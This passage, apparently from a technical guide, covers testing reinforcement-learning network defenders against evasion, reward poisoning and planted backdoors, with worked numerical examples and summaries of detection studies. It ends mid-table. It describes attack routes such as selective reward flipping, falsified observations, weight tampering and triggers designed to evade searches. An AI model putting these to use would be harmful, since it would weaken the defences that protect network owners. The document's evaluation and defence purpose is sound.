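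| SSH failures | File copies | Web requests | Score | Decision | Can the attacker reach it by adding events? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | Leave connected | No |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | Leave connected | No |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.0 | Leave connected | No |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | Isolate | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | −0.1 | Leave connected | Yes, but outside the tested range |

All three failures in the tested range require removing an SSH failure from the record, which an attacker who can only add events cannot do. But this attacker can keep the machine connected by making six web requests, which bring the score to −0.1. Five are already enough, because they bring the score to exactly zero and the machine is disconnected only when the score is above zero. The test missed this attack because its range allows a change of at most one.

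Even without the impossible changes, the test misses a real attack. If each count may only rise by 0 or 1, the lowest possible score is 0.4 and the defender passes, although six web requests defeat it. Widening the range to 6 in both directions would catch this failure, but it would also add many more failures that the attacker cannot cause. In that range, 85 combinations make the defender leave the machine connected, and the attacker can produce only two of them.

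What the tester needs is the set of reachable observations. For this attacker it is

R = {(3 + a, 1 + b, c)}, where a, b and c are whole numbers from 0 up to whatever the attacker's budget allows

A real attacker's actions may be harder to separate. If the attacker has to copy a script onto the machine before sending the web requests, the number of file copies rises to two and the score rises to 0.8. The attacker then needs nine requests instead of six to lower the score to −0.1. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* calls such unintended changes side-effect features. Nobody can list the reachable set by hand for a large policy, but a tester can run the red agent's actions in a simulated or emulated network and record the resulting observations.

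The same work proves that a realisable attack can exist only if an attack on the observation values exists. A tester can therefore use a quick search over observations to rule out realisable attacks, provided the search covers every observation the attacker can cause, which the ±1 range did not.

*Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers got malware past Cylance, a commercial detector, by adding text strings that did not change what the malware did. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* reports an attack by Tan and colleagues that modifies only the packets the attacker sends. It evaded most of the detectors they tested at least 64.2% of the time. These results suggest that a limited attacker can still be effective, although the targets were detectors rather than RL defenders.

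### When the attacker can reach the logs

The claim that an attacker cannot delete events holds only if the logs are secure. Cryptography can show that nobody changed a record after a machine signed it, but not that the record was complete or accurate when it was signed.

This matters most on machines the attacker already controls. *Impair Defenses*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attacker techniques, includes "indicator blocking", in which intruders disable or redirect a machine's sensors. Sending logs to a remote server does not solve this because, as *Accountability of Things* (2023) explains, the server cannot detect that an intruder suppressed an event before the machine sent it. Tamper-evident logs also give limited protection. The guarantee in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) covers only entries made before the intruder gained full control, so the intruder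 can still alter later ones.

FARLAND's own attacker has some power to change what the defender observes. It can replace any program on a compromised machine, so that an ordinary user's actions there no longer produce the events the defender would have observed. The defender also relies partly on counts that the machines themselves report, including SSH failures. The case against direct edits to the observation is therefore convincing for arbitrary changes across the whole observation, but much weaker for missing events from a compromised machine.

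In the worked example, whether the attacker can hide SSH failures depends on which machine reports them. If the attacker guesses passwords from one machine and an uncompromised server reports the failed logins, the attacker cannot remove those reports. Once the attacker controls that server, it can withhold later failures, so results classed as impossible in the ±1 test can occur.

An insider, such as an administrator who may legitimately write to the event database, can alter records without defeating any cryptography, and a few altered records might go unnoticed for months. Molina-Markham and colleagues could reply that such a person has easier ways to do harm, such as switching the defender off, but people would notice that quickly. Some insiders can access only one component, such as the reward code, and manipulating the policy may be their easiest attack. The National Academies list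 insiders and supply-chain weaknesses among the traditional threats that often outweigh the new ones specific to AI.

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker gets access before the defender reaches its owner's network, so the owner's efforts to protect its logs come too late. NIST warns that suppliers may add malicious code to a model, and that attackers may modify the third-party libraries used to build it. Apruzzese and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to compromise a security vendor, but one who did could attack every customer using the product. Supply-chain attacks are worth testing for separately because they are unlikely but could do wide damage.

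Some attackers can influence training without access to stored data. If a company regularly retrains its defender on its own network's activity, an intruder can add to the training data by generating traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this is reliable, because the intruder cannot check which traffic the company uses.

Each kind of access therefore calls for its own test conditions:

| Attacker's access | What the test should allow |
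| --- | --- |
| Ordinary actions on the network | Adding real events, with their side effects |
| Full control of some machines | The same, plus withholding or falsifying later reports from those machines |
| Write access to the event database | Changing any stored observation |
| Access to training or the supply chain | Changing rewards, training data, code or the finished weights |

The National Academies recommend research into red-team exercises for two scenarios, one in which the adversary never breaches the system's security and one in which it tries to breach it before attacking the AI. Reporting the results separately would help a buyer decide what to fix. If the defender fails against ordinary network actions, it needs a better policy or better sensors. If it fails only when an attacker can rewrite the event database, protecting the database may be cheaper than retraining the policy.

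## Testing resistance to poisoning during training

An attacker who can influence training may make the defender perform badly long after the attack ends. A tester can measure this effect by corrupting the training of some policies, training others cleanly, and comparing the results.

### How a false reward changes what the defender learns

Q-learning, one of the simplest RL methods, shows how the corruption enters. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return the defender can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After each action, it moves the estimate a little towards what actually happened:

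Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the move.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine is infected and the defender's estimated value is 0.50 for isolating it and 0.45 for waiting. The defender isolates the machine and receives a reward of 0.8. The highest estimated value in the next state is 0.50, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9.

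| | True reward | Flipped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward r | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | 1.25 | −0.35 |
| Difference from the old estimate of 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.85 |
| New estimate for isolating | 0.575 | 0.415 |
| Action the defender now prefers | Isolate | Wait |

A single flipped reward has reversed the defender's preference, although later unaltered rewards would soon correct it. Even continual flipping may do little harm if the flips are spread evenly. If the attacker flips a random 5% of all rewards, the average reward for every action shrinks by 10%, because 0.95r − 0.05r = 0.9r. The ranking of the actions, and therefore the best policy, stays the same.

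An attacker who chooses which rewards to flip can do much more damage with the same number of flips. If isolating the payroll server accounts for 2% of the training data, an attacker who can flip 5% of all rewards can flip every reward for that action and still have 3% left. A test report should therefore state what percentage of rewards the attacker flipped and how it chose them.

Falsified observations harm training even when every reward is correct. Suppose a false report makes the next state look nearly lost, with a best value of −0.40 instead of 0.50. The estimated value of isolating then falls to 0.494 instead of rising to 0.575. The defender also chooses its next action for a situation that doesn't exist, and then learns from the result.

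PPO has no Q-values, but a flipped reward can do similar damage there by giving a good action a negative advantage.

### The four-cell protocol

The tester trains one group of policies cleanly and another with poisoning, then tests each group with and without the manipulation. The manipulation is whatever the attacker adds to mislead the policy, such as false reports or deceptive actions. An ordinary red agent attacks the network in all four combinations, or cells.

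The table gives invented results for two cases, as the share of test episodes in which the red agent steals a protected file.

| Training | Test | Case 1: hard test | Case 2: damaged policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Without manipulation | 10% | 10% |
| Clean | With manipulation | 60% | 15% |
| Poisoned | Without manipulation | 15% | 60% |
| Poisoned | With manipulation | 65% | 65% |

A tester who ran only the top and bottom rows couldn't tell the two cases apart, because thefts rise from 10% to 65% in both, and might blame poisoning each time. In case 1, a cleanly trained defender does almost as badly under manipulation, so protecting the training data would hardly help. In case 2, the poisoned defender fails even when nobody is manipulating it, and retraining on clean data should fix most of the problem.

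All four cells are also needed to detect effects that appear only in combination. If the first three cells were all 10% and the last was 65%, the poisoning might have planted a response to a trigger. Poisoned training can also help, because a defender that trained against a deceptive attacker may handle one better than a cleanly trained defender.

A fair comparison requires training both groups with the same algorithm, settings, networks and number of steps, and using the same rule to choose which version of a policy to keep. The tester should stop all learning before the test and score the policies on true outcomes, since a poisoned reward would make the poisoned policies look better than they are. Testing saved versions from several points in training shows whether the damage lasts or the policy merely learns more slowly.

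Each group also needs several policies, trained from different random seeds. Bates and colleagues found that policies trained with the same recipe can differ enormously, so a thousand test episodes on one policy from each group would be weak evidence about the effect of poisoning. With five policies in each group, the probability that every poisoned policy scores worse than every clean one by chance alone is 1 in 252. With three in each group, it is 1 in 20.

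### Experiments on software-defined networks

In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018), Han, Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned the training of RL defenders by tampering with rewards and observations. In a software-defined network, a central program controls how traffic flows, so a defender can cut off a machine by changing a few rules.

Han and colleagues used an emulated network with 32 nodes and 48 links. The attacker started on three nodes and spread towards a critical server. The defender received 80 yes-or-no values, one for each node and link, and chose among 68 actions. It could isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the critical server, or do nothing. The researchers assumed a detector that finds 90% of compromised nodes and raises no false alarms.

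The researchers trained two kinds of defender. One used double deep Q-networks (DDQN), a neural version of Q-learning that corrects the standard algorithm's tendency to overestimate values. The other used asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which trains an actor and a critic on many parallel copies of the task. Without tampering, the DDQN defender kept 21 nodes safe and connected to the critical server, and the A3C defender kept 20.

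In the reward attack, the attacker flipped the signs of up to 5% of the rewards, choosing the flips it expected to increase the training error most. The error increased, but the defender still learned the best actions after a delay, which could be long. One likely reason is that the attacker aimed to make the defender's predictions less accurate, which does not necessarily make a wrong action look best.

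Tampering with the observations did far more damage. At each step, the attacker could make one healthy node look compromised and one compromised node look healthy, choosing the pair that made the defender's preferred action look least attractive. With full access to the model and a free choice of nodes, this attack cut the average number of nodes saved from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C. Han and colleagues repeated each set of experiments 15 to 25 times.

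They then weakened the attacker in several ways. When the attacker could falsify reports from only two chosen nodes in each direction, the defenders still saved fewer than half as many nodes as before. An attacker without access to the model did almost as much damage by training a substitute and using it to choose the false reports. Restricting the tampering to the first three steps of each episode reduced the harm but didn't prevent it.

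*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) gave the attacker a more limited view of a larger network of 100 nodes and 172 links. The attacker could see 34 nodes in one setup and 51 in the other, and had no access to the defender's model. It trained its own DDQN model on the visible part of the network and used it to attack both DDQN and A3C defenders. Without tampering, the best policies saved 92 nodes in the first setup and 82 in the second.

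At each step, the attacker could make one or two healthy nodes look compromised and one or two compromised nodes look healthy. It could make only four, six or eight particular nodes look compromised, and only two look healthy. Its attacks were generally more effective when it could see more of the network. With six nodes available to make look compromised, though, one false report of each kind did more harm than two. Han and colleagues think this is because the smaller attack could continue for more training steps. A tester should therefore try several limits on the number of false reports and not assume that the highest limit is the worst case.

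This attacker still had some help that an outsider might lack. The researchers chose the nodes by first running the unrestricted attack, and the selection differed between DDQN and A3C defenders.

The 2018 study also tried a defence that increased positive rewards by 5% to encourage the actions the attacker was trying to prevent. It seemed promising on the small network but did not work well on the larger one. The 2019 study replaced it with inversion, which tries to undo the false reports. The attacker looks for changes that lower the value of the defender's preferred action, so the defender looks for changes that raise it and trains on the corrected observation.

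Han and colleagues tested inversion against their strongest attack, with 51 visible nodes and two false reports in each direction. Inversion reduced the share of experiments in which the attacker captured the critical server from almost 100% to less than 30% on average. It helped even when the defender assumed the wrong number of false reports. When there was no attack, defenders using inversion usually still learned the best actions, though some DDQN defenders saved one node fewer.

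Inversion slows training considerably because the defender must check every node at every step. It may also reinforce the wrong action if the false reports have already changed which action the defender prefers. The attacker starts from the action the defender would prefer in the true state, but the defender can only start from the action it prefers in the falsified state.

Neither study gives results for a cleanly trained defender facing the same false reports, or for the poisoned defenders once the reports are accurate again. The fall from 21 nodes to 3.3 could therefore include both lasting damage to the defender's policy and the effect of misleading it while it acts. Han and colleagues were considering a defender that keeps learning in operation, so the two effects would occur together. Testing a frozen copy of the policy separately would still have shown how much damage remained.

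### FARLAND and the Livermore study

Molina-Markham and colleagues used FARLAND for their ten-node experiment, in which user-like actions kept the defender from learning a suitable policy. They first trained defenders against the ordinary attacker with the algorithms PPO, A3C and APEX-DQN, a version of deep Q-learning that collects experience on many machines at once. Training lasted about 5 million steps, or roughly 120,000 episodes. An episode ended when the attacker stole a real or fake file, or after 100 steps.

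The results depended heavily on the settings even without deception. With a learning rate of 0.0001, APEX-DQN learned to trap the attacker in a fake network, and its average reward approached 1. PPO with a learning rate of 0.01 let the attacker steal the real file most of the time. The defender that later failed under deception used the successful APEX-DQN settings.

In their position paper *Network Defense is Not a Game*, Molina-Markham and colleagues describe this as the effect of changing the behaviour of an attacker that the defender had been handling acceptably. The plotted results show a defender learning while the deceptive attacker was already present, although the description sounds like a test of a finished policy.

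The experiment therefore fills only the top and bottom rows of the four-cell table. The defender may have learned the wrong lessons from the user-like actions, or those actions may have made the attacker so hard to recognise that any defender would have struggled. APEX-DQN may also have needed more training or a different learning rate for a harder task, particularly since PPO failed at one learning rate even without deception. Testing the original defender against the deceptive attacker, and the second defender against the ordinary one, would have helped separate these explanations.

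Colon's *Measuring the Efficacy of Black-Box Attacks against Autonomous Reinforcement-Learning-based Cybersecurity Tools* reports a feasibility study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US. The study tested attacks on a different kind of security tool, an RL program that recommends which parts of a network to map. A collection of published attacks, including data poisoning and reward manipulation, reduced the program's effectiveness by as much as 50%. Adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead a model, also steered it towards honeypots and away from the real network.

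This is useful evidence that such attacks work on security tools other than defenders. But Colon's summary gives neither the number of trials nor the attacker's budget, and 50% is the worst result, not the average, so the summary isn't enough to estimate how much poisoning would harm a defender.

### When cheap reward poisoning is possible

In later work on reward poisoning, researchers pay more attention to timing and task structure. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) studies an RL controller for a wireless network. The attacker flips or shrinks rewards only when the controller is doing well, which teaches it that its best actions are harmful. A tester could adapt this idea by poisoning a cyber defender's rewards only after it has begun to contain attacks.

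*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines when an attacker can teach a learner a chosen target policy by making only small changes to the rewards. The changes count as small if their total grows more slowly than the number of training episodes, so that the average change per episode falls towards zero.

Their answer applies to linear Markov decision processes, where a list of features φ(s, a) describes each action in each state. The reward is the sum of those features weighted by θ, and the probabilities of the next state are also linear in the features. The attacker looks for false weights that keep the rewards for the target actions unchanged but make the target action best, by a margin of at least ε, in every state the target policy visits. The attacker then doesn't need to change the reward when the learner takes the target action. An attack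 that requires little total change to the rewards exists if and only if the largest possible margin, ε*, is above zero.

A one-step example with a single feature shows how an attack can be impossible. Suppose the feature value is 0.5 for waiting and 1 for isolating, and the weight is 0.6, so the rewards are 0.3 and 0.6. An attacker who wants the defender to wait must leave the reward for waiting at 0.3, which fixes the weight at 0.6. Isolating therefore still earns 0.6, and ε* is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. If the two actions had separate features, the attacker could lower the reward for isolating without changing the reward for waiting.

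Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried this on approximate linear models of three control tasks. The attacker taught the target policy in 97% to 100% of cases where their calculation predicted a vulnerable model, and failed in 88% to 93% of cases where it predicted a robust one. But the models varied between training runs, so the same task could be rated vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The researchers also warn that the guarantee might not hold for the original, non-linear task.

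Even a correct finding of robustness would not rule out an attacker like the one in the 2018 experiment. That attacker could flip 5% of all rewards, so its budget grew in proportion to the length of training. The theorem rules out only attackers whose budgets grow more slowly than that.

### Certified limits on the damage

A certificate is a proof that no attacker within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. *COPA* (2022) obtains one by dividing recorded episodes into separate groups, training a policy on each group and letting the policies vote on every action. Suppose 35 of 50 policies vote to restore a machine and 15 vote to inspect it. Each poisoned episode affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Nine poisoned episodes could at worst narrow the vote to 26 to 24, so the decision to restore is certified against nine.

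COPA can also certify a minimum total reward, but it does so by searching every course an episode could take. Liu, Cullen and colleagues point out in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this search is incompatible with environments that involve chance, which would exclude CAGE 4. The search also grows so quickly that COPA could cover only 400 of the usual 2,000 steps in the Atari game Freeway.

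Their own method allows for chance. It adds random noise during training, using a technique called differential privacy, so that changing a few records cannot greatly change which policies are likely to result. If J(π) is the expected return after clean training and π̃ is a policy trained on poisoned data, one version of the certificate is

J(π̃) ≥ e^(−ε)(J(π) − bδ)

Here b is the largest possible return, and ε and δ limit how much the attacker's permitted changes can affect the outcome of training. With invented values of J(π) = 16, b = 30, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the poisoned policy has an expected return of at least 9.7.

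The certificate holds when the dataset is fixed, returns are bounded, training uses the required noise, and the attacker adds, deletes or alters no more than a set number of records. A second certificate, for single decisions, guarantees that the poisoned policy would choose the same action as the clean one, but not that the action is good.

In Freeway, Liu and colleagues certified that performance would fall by no more than half if an attacker poisoned 7.17% of the recorded games, about 70 of 976. In Breakout, another Atari game, the limit was 2.05%. They give COPA's limit for Freeway as 0.008%, which would be less than a tenth of one game in this dataset, so the two Freeway percentages are hard to compare. Stronger guarantees also require more noise, which makes the policy worse even without an attack. In Breakout, the noisiest setting cut one algorithm's average score from 389.3 to 102.7.

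*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to certify machine-learning models in general more precisely than earlier methods, which overestimate what an attacker could achieve and so may fail to certify a safe model. The new method is "sound and complete", meaning that it certifies a model if and only if the model is robust to the attacks it covers.

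The assumption of a fixed dataset doesn't fit how researchers usually train cyber defenders, because the policy's own actions determine what data it sees next. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), for example, trains its defenders with PPO for 500,000 steps in the CAGE 2 simulator. One false reward early in such training could change thousands of later observations without further tampering, so limiting the number of altered records no longer limits the attacker's influence.

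Liu and colleagues' certificates would fit better if a company trained its defender only on records of past activity. Even then, an intruder active for three weeks of a year could have affected about 6% of the records, which is within the limit for Freeway but well above the limit for Breakout. The limit for network defence is unknown because none of these works reports testing its certificate on a cyber defender.

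## Searching for hidden backdoors

A backdoored policy can pass every ordinary test because it behaves normally until its trigger appears. For example, a supplier could plant the flaw described earlier, in which three unusual alerts in a certain order make the defender fail.

Vyas (2025), in *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, defines a successful backdoor by comparing a backdoored policy π_b with a normal policy π*. R(π, E) is the expected total reward of policy π in the ordinary environment E, and Ẽ is the same environment with the trigger present:

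- |R(π*, E) − R(π_b, E)| < ε₁, so the two policies perform almost equally well without the trigger.
- R(π*, E) − R(π_b, Ẽ) is as large as possible, so the trigger does great damage to the backdoored policy.
- |R(π*, E) − R(π*, Ẽ)| < ε₂, so the trigger hardly affects the normal policy.

The last condition separates a backdoor from a weakness that any policy might have.

If a trigger arises by chance in one episode out of a million, the probability of meeting it at least once in n episodes is

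1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

The chance of meeting the trigger is about 1% in 10,000 test episodes and 0.01% in the usual 100 episodes of CAGE 4. Raising it to 95% takes about three million episodes, or 1.5 billion steps in CAGE 4. A tester who does meet the trigger might still not notice. If one triggered episode lowers the defender's score by 2,000 points, the average over 10,000 episodes falls by only 0.2 points.

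In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) measured how well a backdoor can be hidden. They trained simulated robots for two-player contests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and planted a backdoor that made a robot lose when its opponent briefly stood still. The table gives the robots' win rates over 1,000 games.

| Contest | Normal robot | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
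| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race, four-legged robots | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Race, humanoids | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| Blocking a runner, humanoids | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

In the first three contests, the difference in win rate between a normal robot and an untriggered backdoored one is within sampling noise. In Sumo the difference is too large to be noise, so a tester with a normal robot for comparison might have become suspicious. But buyers often don't have one, and a lower win rate could just mean that the supplier trained the robot less well.

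Further training on clean data did not reliably remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues retrained the robots on 1,000 normal episodes, which raised their win rate in the presence of the trigger in three contests, with the best result an increase from 23.8% to 39.0%. In the humanoid race, the win rate fell from 9.9% to 5.0%. The researchers suspect that the trigger appears too rarely in normal episodes for the robots to unlearn their response. A company that buys a defender and continues training it on its own network may also fail to remove a backdoor.

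### How a backdoor gets in

One route is poisoning, either by someone who can alter the training data, rewards or simulator, or by a contractor who runs the whole training process. Vyas argues that earlier research assumed attackers with unrealistically broad access to training, and demonstrates three attacks that need less:

- The first goes through a supplied software component. The attacker corrupts the part of the training software that stores recent experience, and the developer's own code stays unchanged.
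- Another alters the weights of a finished policy and needs no training data. A company that downloads a trained model from a public repository could receive one that somebody has altered in this way.
- The last changes the weights in the memory of the machine that runs the policy, by exploiting a hardware fault. The policy was clean when its developers trained and tested it, so no test before deployment could have found the backdoor. Vyas leaves the step from simulation to real hardware for future work.

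In Atari games, the trigger is typically a small patch of pixels that appears in a single observation, while in the MuJoCo contests it is something the opponent does over several steps. Against a network defender, a sequence of actions seems more practical, because an intruder usually can't edit the defender's observations directly. An intruder who controls several machines might still set off a chosen combination of alerts at once.

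### Detection with the weights or a clean environment

The detection methods an evaluator can use depend on what the supplier provides. An evaluator with access to the policy network can record its activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce for each observation. Vyas built a detector called Neural Watchdog on the idea that even an ordinary-looking trigger should produce unusual activations.

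He tested it in MiniGrid, where an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal square. The trigger was in-distribution, meaning it resembled things the agent normally observes. Some neurons responded significantly differently to the trigger than to the goal. Vyas then collected activations from clean episodes and trained simple classifiers to flag abnormal activations. The classifiers detected up to 92% of episodes containing a trigger, with a false-alarm rate as low as 3%. The detector leaves the policy unchanged, so it affects normal performance only if a false alarm leads someone to interrupt the agent.

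A 3% false-alarm rate could still be far too high for a network. If one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger, a detector that catches 92% of triggers at that false-alarm rate would raise 92 correct alarms and about 3,000 false ones over 100,000 episodes. The detector also works only once the trigger appears, so it is more useful for monitoring a policy in operation than for clearing it beforehand.

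Other methods need a trusted environment with no triggers, but not the policy's weights. Bharti and colleagues proposed recording the policy's observations in such an environment to learn how they normally vary. A filter then removes any unusual component from each new observation before it reaches the policy.

Vyas tested this filter on Breakout, in which the player clears tiles with a bouncing ball. About 21,000 clean observations were enough for the filter to remove a trigger that was a white square in the corner of the screen and restore the agent's score. The filter failed when the trigger was a missing tile, however many observations it had, because missing tiles are a normal part of the game. The filter also took several days to prepare, longer than the agent took to train.

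A cyber defender would probably face the harder version of this problem. Suspicious-connection alerts occur during normal operation in Zone A, so a filter of this kind would be unlikely to remove a trigger made of them.

### Detection by queries alone

If the supplier provides only a running product, the evaluator can still play the attacker in a simulator and look for actions that make the policy collapse. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, did this by training an opponent whose reward is the negative of the target's reward. The opponent acts for 10 or 40 steps and then does nothing for 50 more, because the damage from a trigger takes time to appear. (Their method for repairing the policy retrains it and so needs the weights, but detection doesn't.)

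Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 normal agents in each MuJoCo contest. The success rate of a single search from one random starting condition was as low as 11.6%, for four-legged robots. At that rate, 25 independent searches are needed for a 95% chance of finding a trigger at least once. When they ran many searches per agent and counted one success as proof of a backdoor, they classified every agent correctly. They acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to attackers who design a backdoor to evade it, but argue that such a backdoor would be less effective and easier to notice.

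Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, replaced the trained opponent with planning. Their method looks for the sequence of attacker actions a₁, …, a_T that maximises

E[Σ_t γ^(t−1) (−r_t)]

where r_t is the target's reward at step t. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences, simulates what follows from each, and spends more of its time on the branches where the target has done worst. Where actions are continuous, such as the movement of a limb, it sometimes tries a random new action and otherwise samples close to the best one so far. It then replays each candidate to check that it reliably causes a failure, such as a humanoid falling over.

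Chen and colleagues used two MuJoCo races and a simulated mobile network in which the policy connects phones to base stations and one malicious phone supplies the trigger. They trained ten backdoored policies for each environment and ran searches from 500 random seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per search. They grouped the mobile-network backdoors by how often the trigger activated them. The table gives the share of searches that found a trigger.

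| Environment | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race, four-legged robots | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Race, humanoids | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, activates almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, activates sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, activates rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The method reported no triggers in normal policies. Planning helped most with the stealthiest backdoors. PolicyCleanse was hardly better than random search for the four-legged robots.

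Plan2Cleanse can also protect a policy in operation. When an opponent's action resembles a known trigger, Plan2Cleanse simulates several responses and substitutes the best one. In the humanoid race, this raised the win rate under the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%. With four-legged robots, the win rate reached only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse.

The methods differ in how much they lower the policy's score when nobody is attacking. In Breakout, the backdoored policy scored 22.93 without a trigger, and Plan2Cleanse left this score unchanged. The clean-environment filter lowered it to 21.46, and BIRD, which resets suspicious neurons and then retrains the policy, lowered it to 19.90. Chen and colleagues also tried a method called SHINE, but could not reproduce its published results even after corresponding with its first author.

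### From games and robots to cyber defence

These detection rates come from games, simulated robots and a simulated mobile network, not from a cyber-defence environment. Vyas, whose thesis is motivated partly by network defence, lists this as a limitation but expects the methods to transfer easily to CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges.

That seems optimistic for methods that search for triggers. A humanoid that falls has obviously failed, but a cyber defender that ignores one server may lose few points. The evaluator would have to define the failure in advance, for example as the theft of a protected file, and search for triggers that cause it, which Chen and colleagues' method allows.

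False alarms may also be harder to avoid with a network defender, because a search will probably find damaging sequences against even a clean one. By contrast, a well-trained humanoid doesn't usually fall because its opponent bends an arm, so a sequence that makes it fall is suspicious. Kang and colleagues' check with an independently trained policy would help. If both policies fail against the same sequence, the cause is probably an ordinary weakness. A backdoor is more likely if only the supplied policy fails, although differences in training could also explain that.

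Whether a flaw is a backdoor or an ordinary weakness matters a great deal for deciding what to do next. A developer can try to train away an ordinary weakness, but a backdoor is a reason to distrust everything else from the same source. The distinction matters less for deciding whether to deploy the defender, since an attacker can exploit either kind of flaw.

### What an unsuccessful search establishes

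An unsuccessful search is evidence against the kinds of backdoor that the search would probably have found. Suppose, with an invented figure, that an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that a policy has a backdoor. A search that finds 73.5% of backdoors and raises no false alarms comes back empty. The probability is now

(0.01 × 0.265) / (0.01 × 0.265 + 0.99) ≈ 0.27%

If the search never tries the backdoor's kind of trigger, the detection rate is zero and the probability stays at 1%. Repeating the search from other seeds helps only when earlier searches missed the backdoor by chance. The 73.5% is also an average over searches on a small number of policies, so backdoors in some policies may be hard to find from any seed.

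The triggers in these experiments were also not especially rare. For the hardest group in the mobile network, 1.5% of random searches succeeded within 1,000 episodes, or roughly one success per 66,000 episodes. A one-in-a-million trigger would be about 15 times rarer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rare triggers, though they expect it to find them more often than random search.

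Tree search's advantage probably depends on whether part of a trigger has a partial effect. If the first few actions already make the policy perform slightly worse, tree search can use that signal to find the rest, but it has no such guide if nothing changes until the sequence is complete. With 20 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are about 10 trillion sequences, and 500,000 episodes would cover at most one in 20 million of them. An attacker who knew how evaluators search would presumably prefer a trigger with no partial effect, provided the policy could learn it reliably.

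The best way to find out what a search can detect is to plant backdoors on purpose, as in mutation testing. An evaluator could train several backdoored CAGE 4 defenders with different kinds of trigger, mix them with clean ones, and have a colleague run the search without knowing which is which. The evaluator would then report any "no backdoor found" result with the detection rate for each kind of trigger, the false-alarm rate and the number of episodes searched.

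### What provenance records add

A provenance record lists where the training data, software and weights came from, who could change them, and when. It can include a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Behavioural tests only sample what a policy does, and a backdoor's trigger may be too rare for any search to find. Even then, a provenance record helps establish who had the opportunity to plant the backdoor.

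How much the record helps depends on the route:

| Where the backdoor enters | What a record can add |
| --- | --- |
| Training data, rewards or simulator | Who supplied them, and which sources to leave out when retraining |
| A supplied software component | The exact version, so that a later warning about it identifies every affected policy |
| Weights altered after training | A fingerprint from the end of training that no longer matches the file |
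| A dishonest supplier | Little, unless someone independent observed or repeated the training |
| The memory of the running machine | A fingerprint against which the operator can check the weights in memory |

A matching fingerprint proves only that the file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was recorded. If the policy already had a backdoor at that point, the fingerprint will still match. A buyer with serious doubts about a supplier could ask for the data and code and retrain the policy on its own machines. This would rule out tampering with the weights after training, but not a backdoor in the data or code, so the buyer would still need to examine both.

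## Testing resistance to altered observations

Even a defender with clean training and no backdoor needs an evasion test, which measures the most damage an attacker can do by falsifying the defender's observations within stated limits.

### The worst-case observation

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the test formally. When the network is in a true state s, the attacker shows the policy a substitute ŝ from an allowed set B(s). The policy chooses its action from the substitute, but the network moves on from the true state, so the attacker can do harm only by misleading the policy into wrong actions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns that some researchers use "robust reinforcement learning" for a different test, in which the environment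 itself responds in the worst possible way for the policy. A buyer who reads that a defender is robust should check which test the supplier ran.

For a fixed policy π, the expected return from state s under the most damaging attacker is

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The policy's probabilities depend on ŝ, while the reward and the next state depend on s. Because V(s′) accounts for everything the attacker can do later, the formula minimises the return of the whole episode rather than the quality of a single decision.

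Zhang and colleagues assume that the policy normally observes the full state. A cyber defender observes only φ(s), so the attacker replaces φ(s). The attacker may also know things about the network that the defender doesn't. The set of replacement observations allowed in the test should follow from the threat model. For instance, if the attacker controls three machines, the set should contain only observations that differ from φ(s) solely in what those machines report.

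The attack that changes the most decisions does not necessarily do the most harm, as a short example shows. An intruder has an undetected foothold on the payroll server, and the episode lasts two steps. The policy restores the server when it receives an alert and otherwise waits. Each restoration loses the defence one point and removes the intruder at once. If the intruder is still there at step 2, it starts disrupting the server and sets off an alert. The defence then loses ten points unless the policy restores the server. The attacker can add a false alert or hide a real one.

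| What the attacker falsifies | Decisions changed | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
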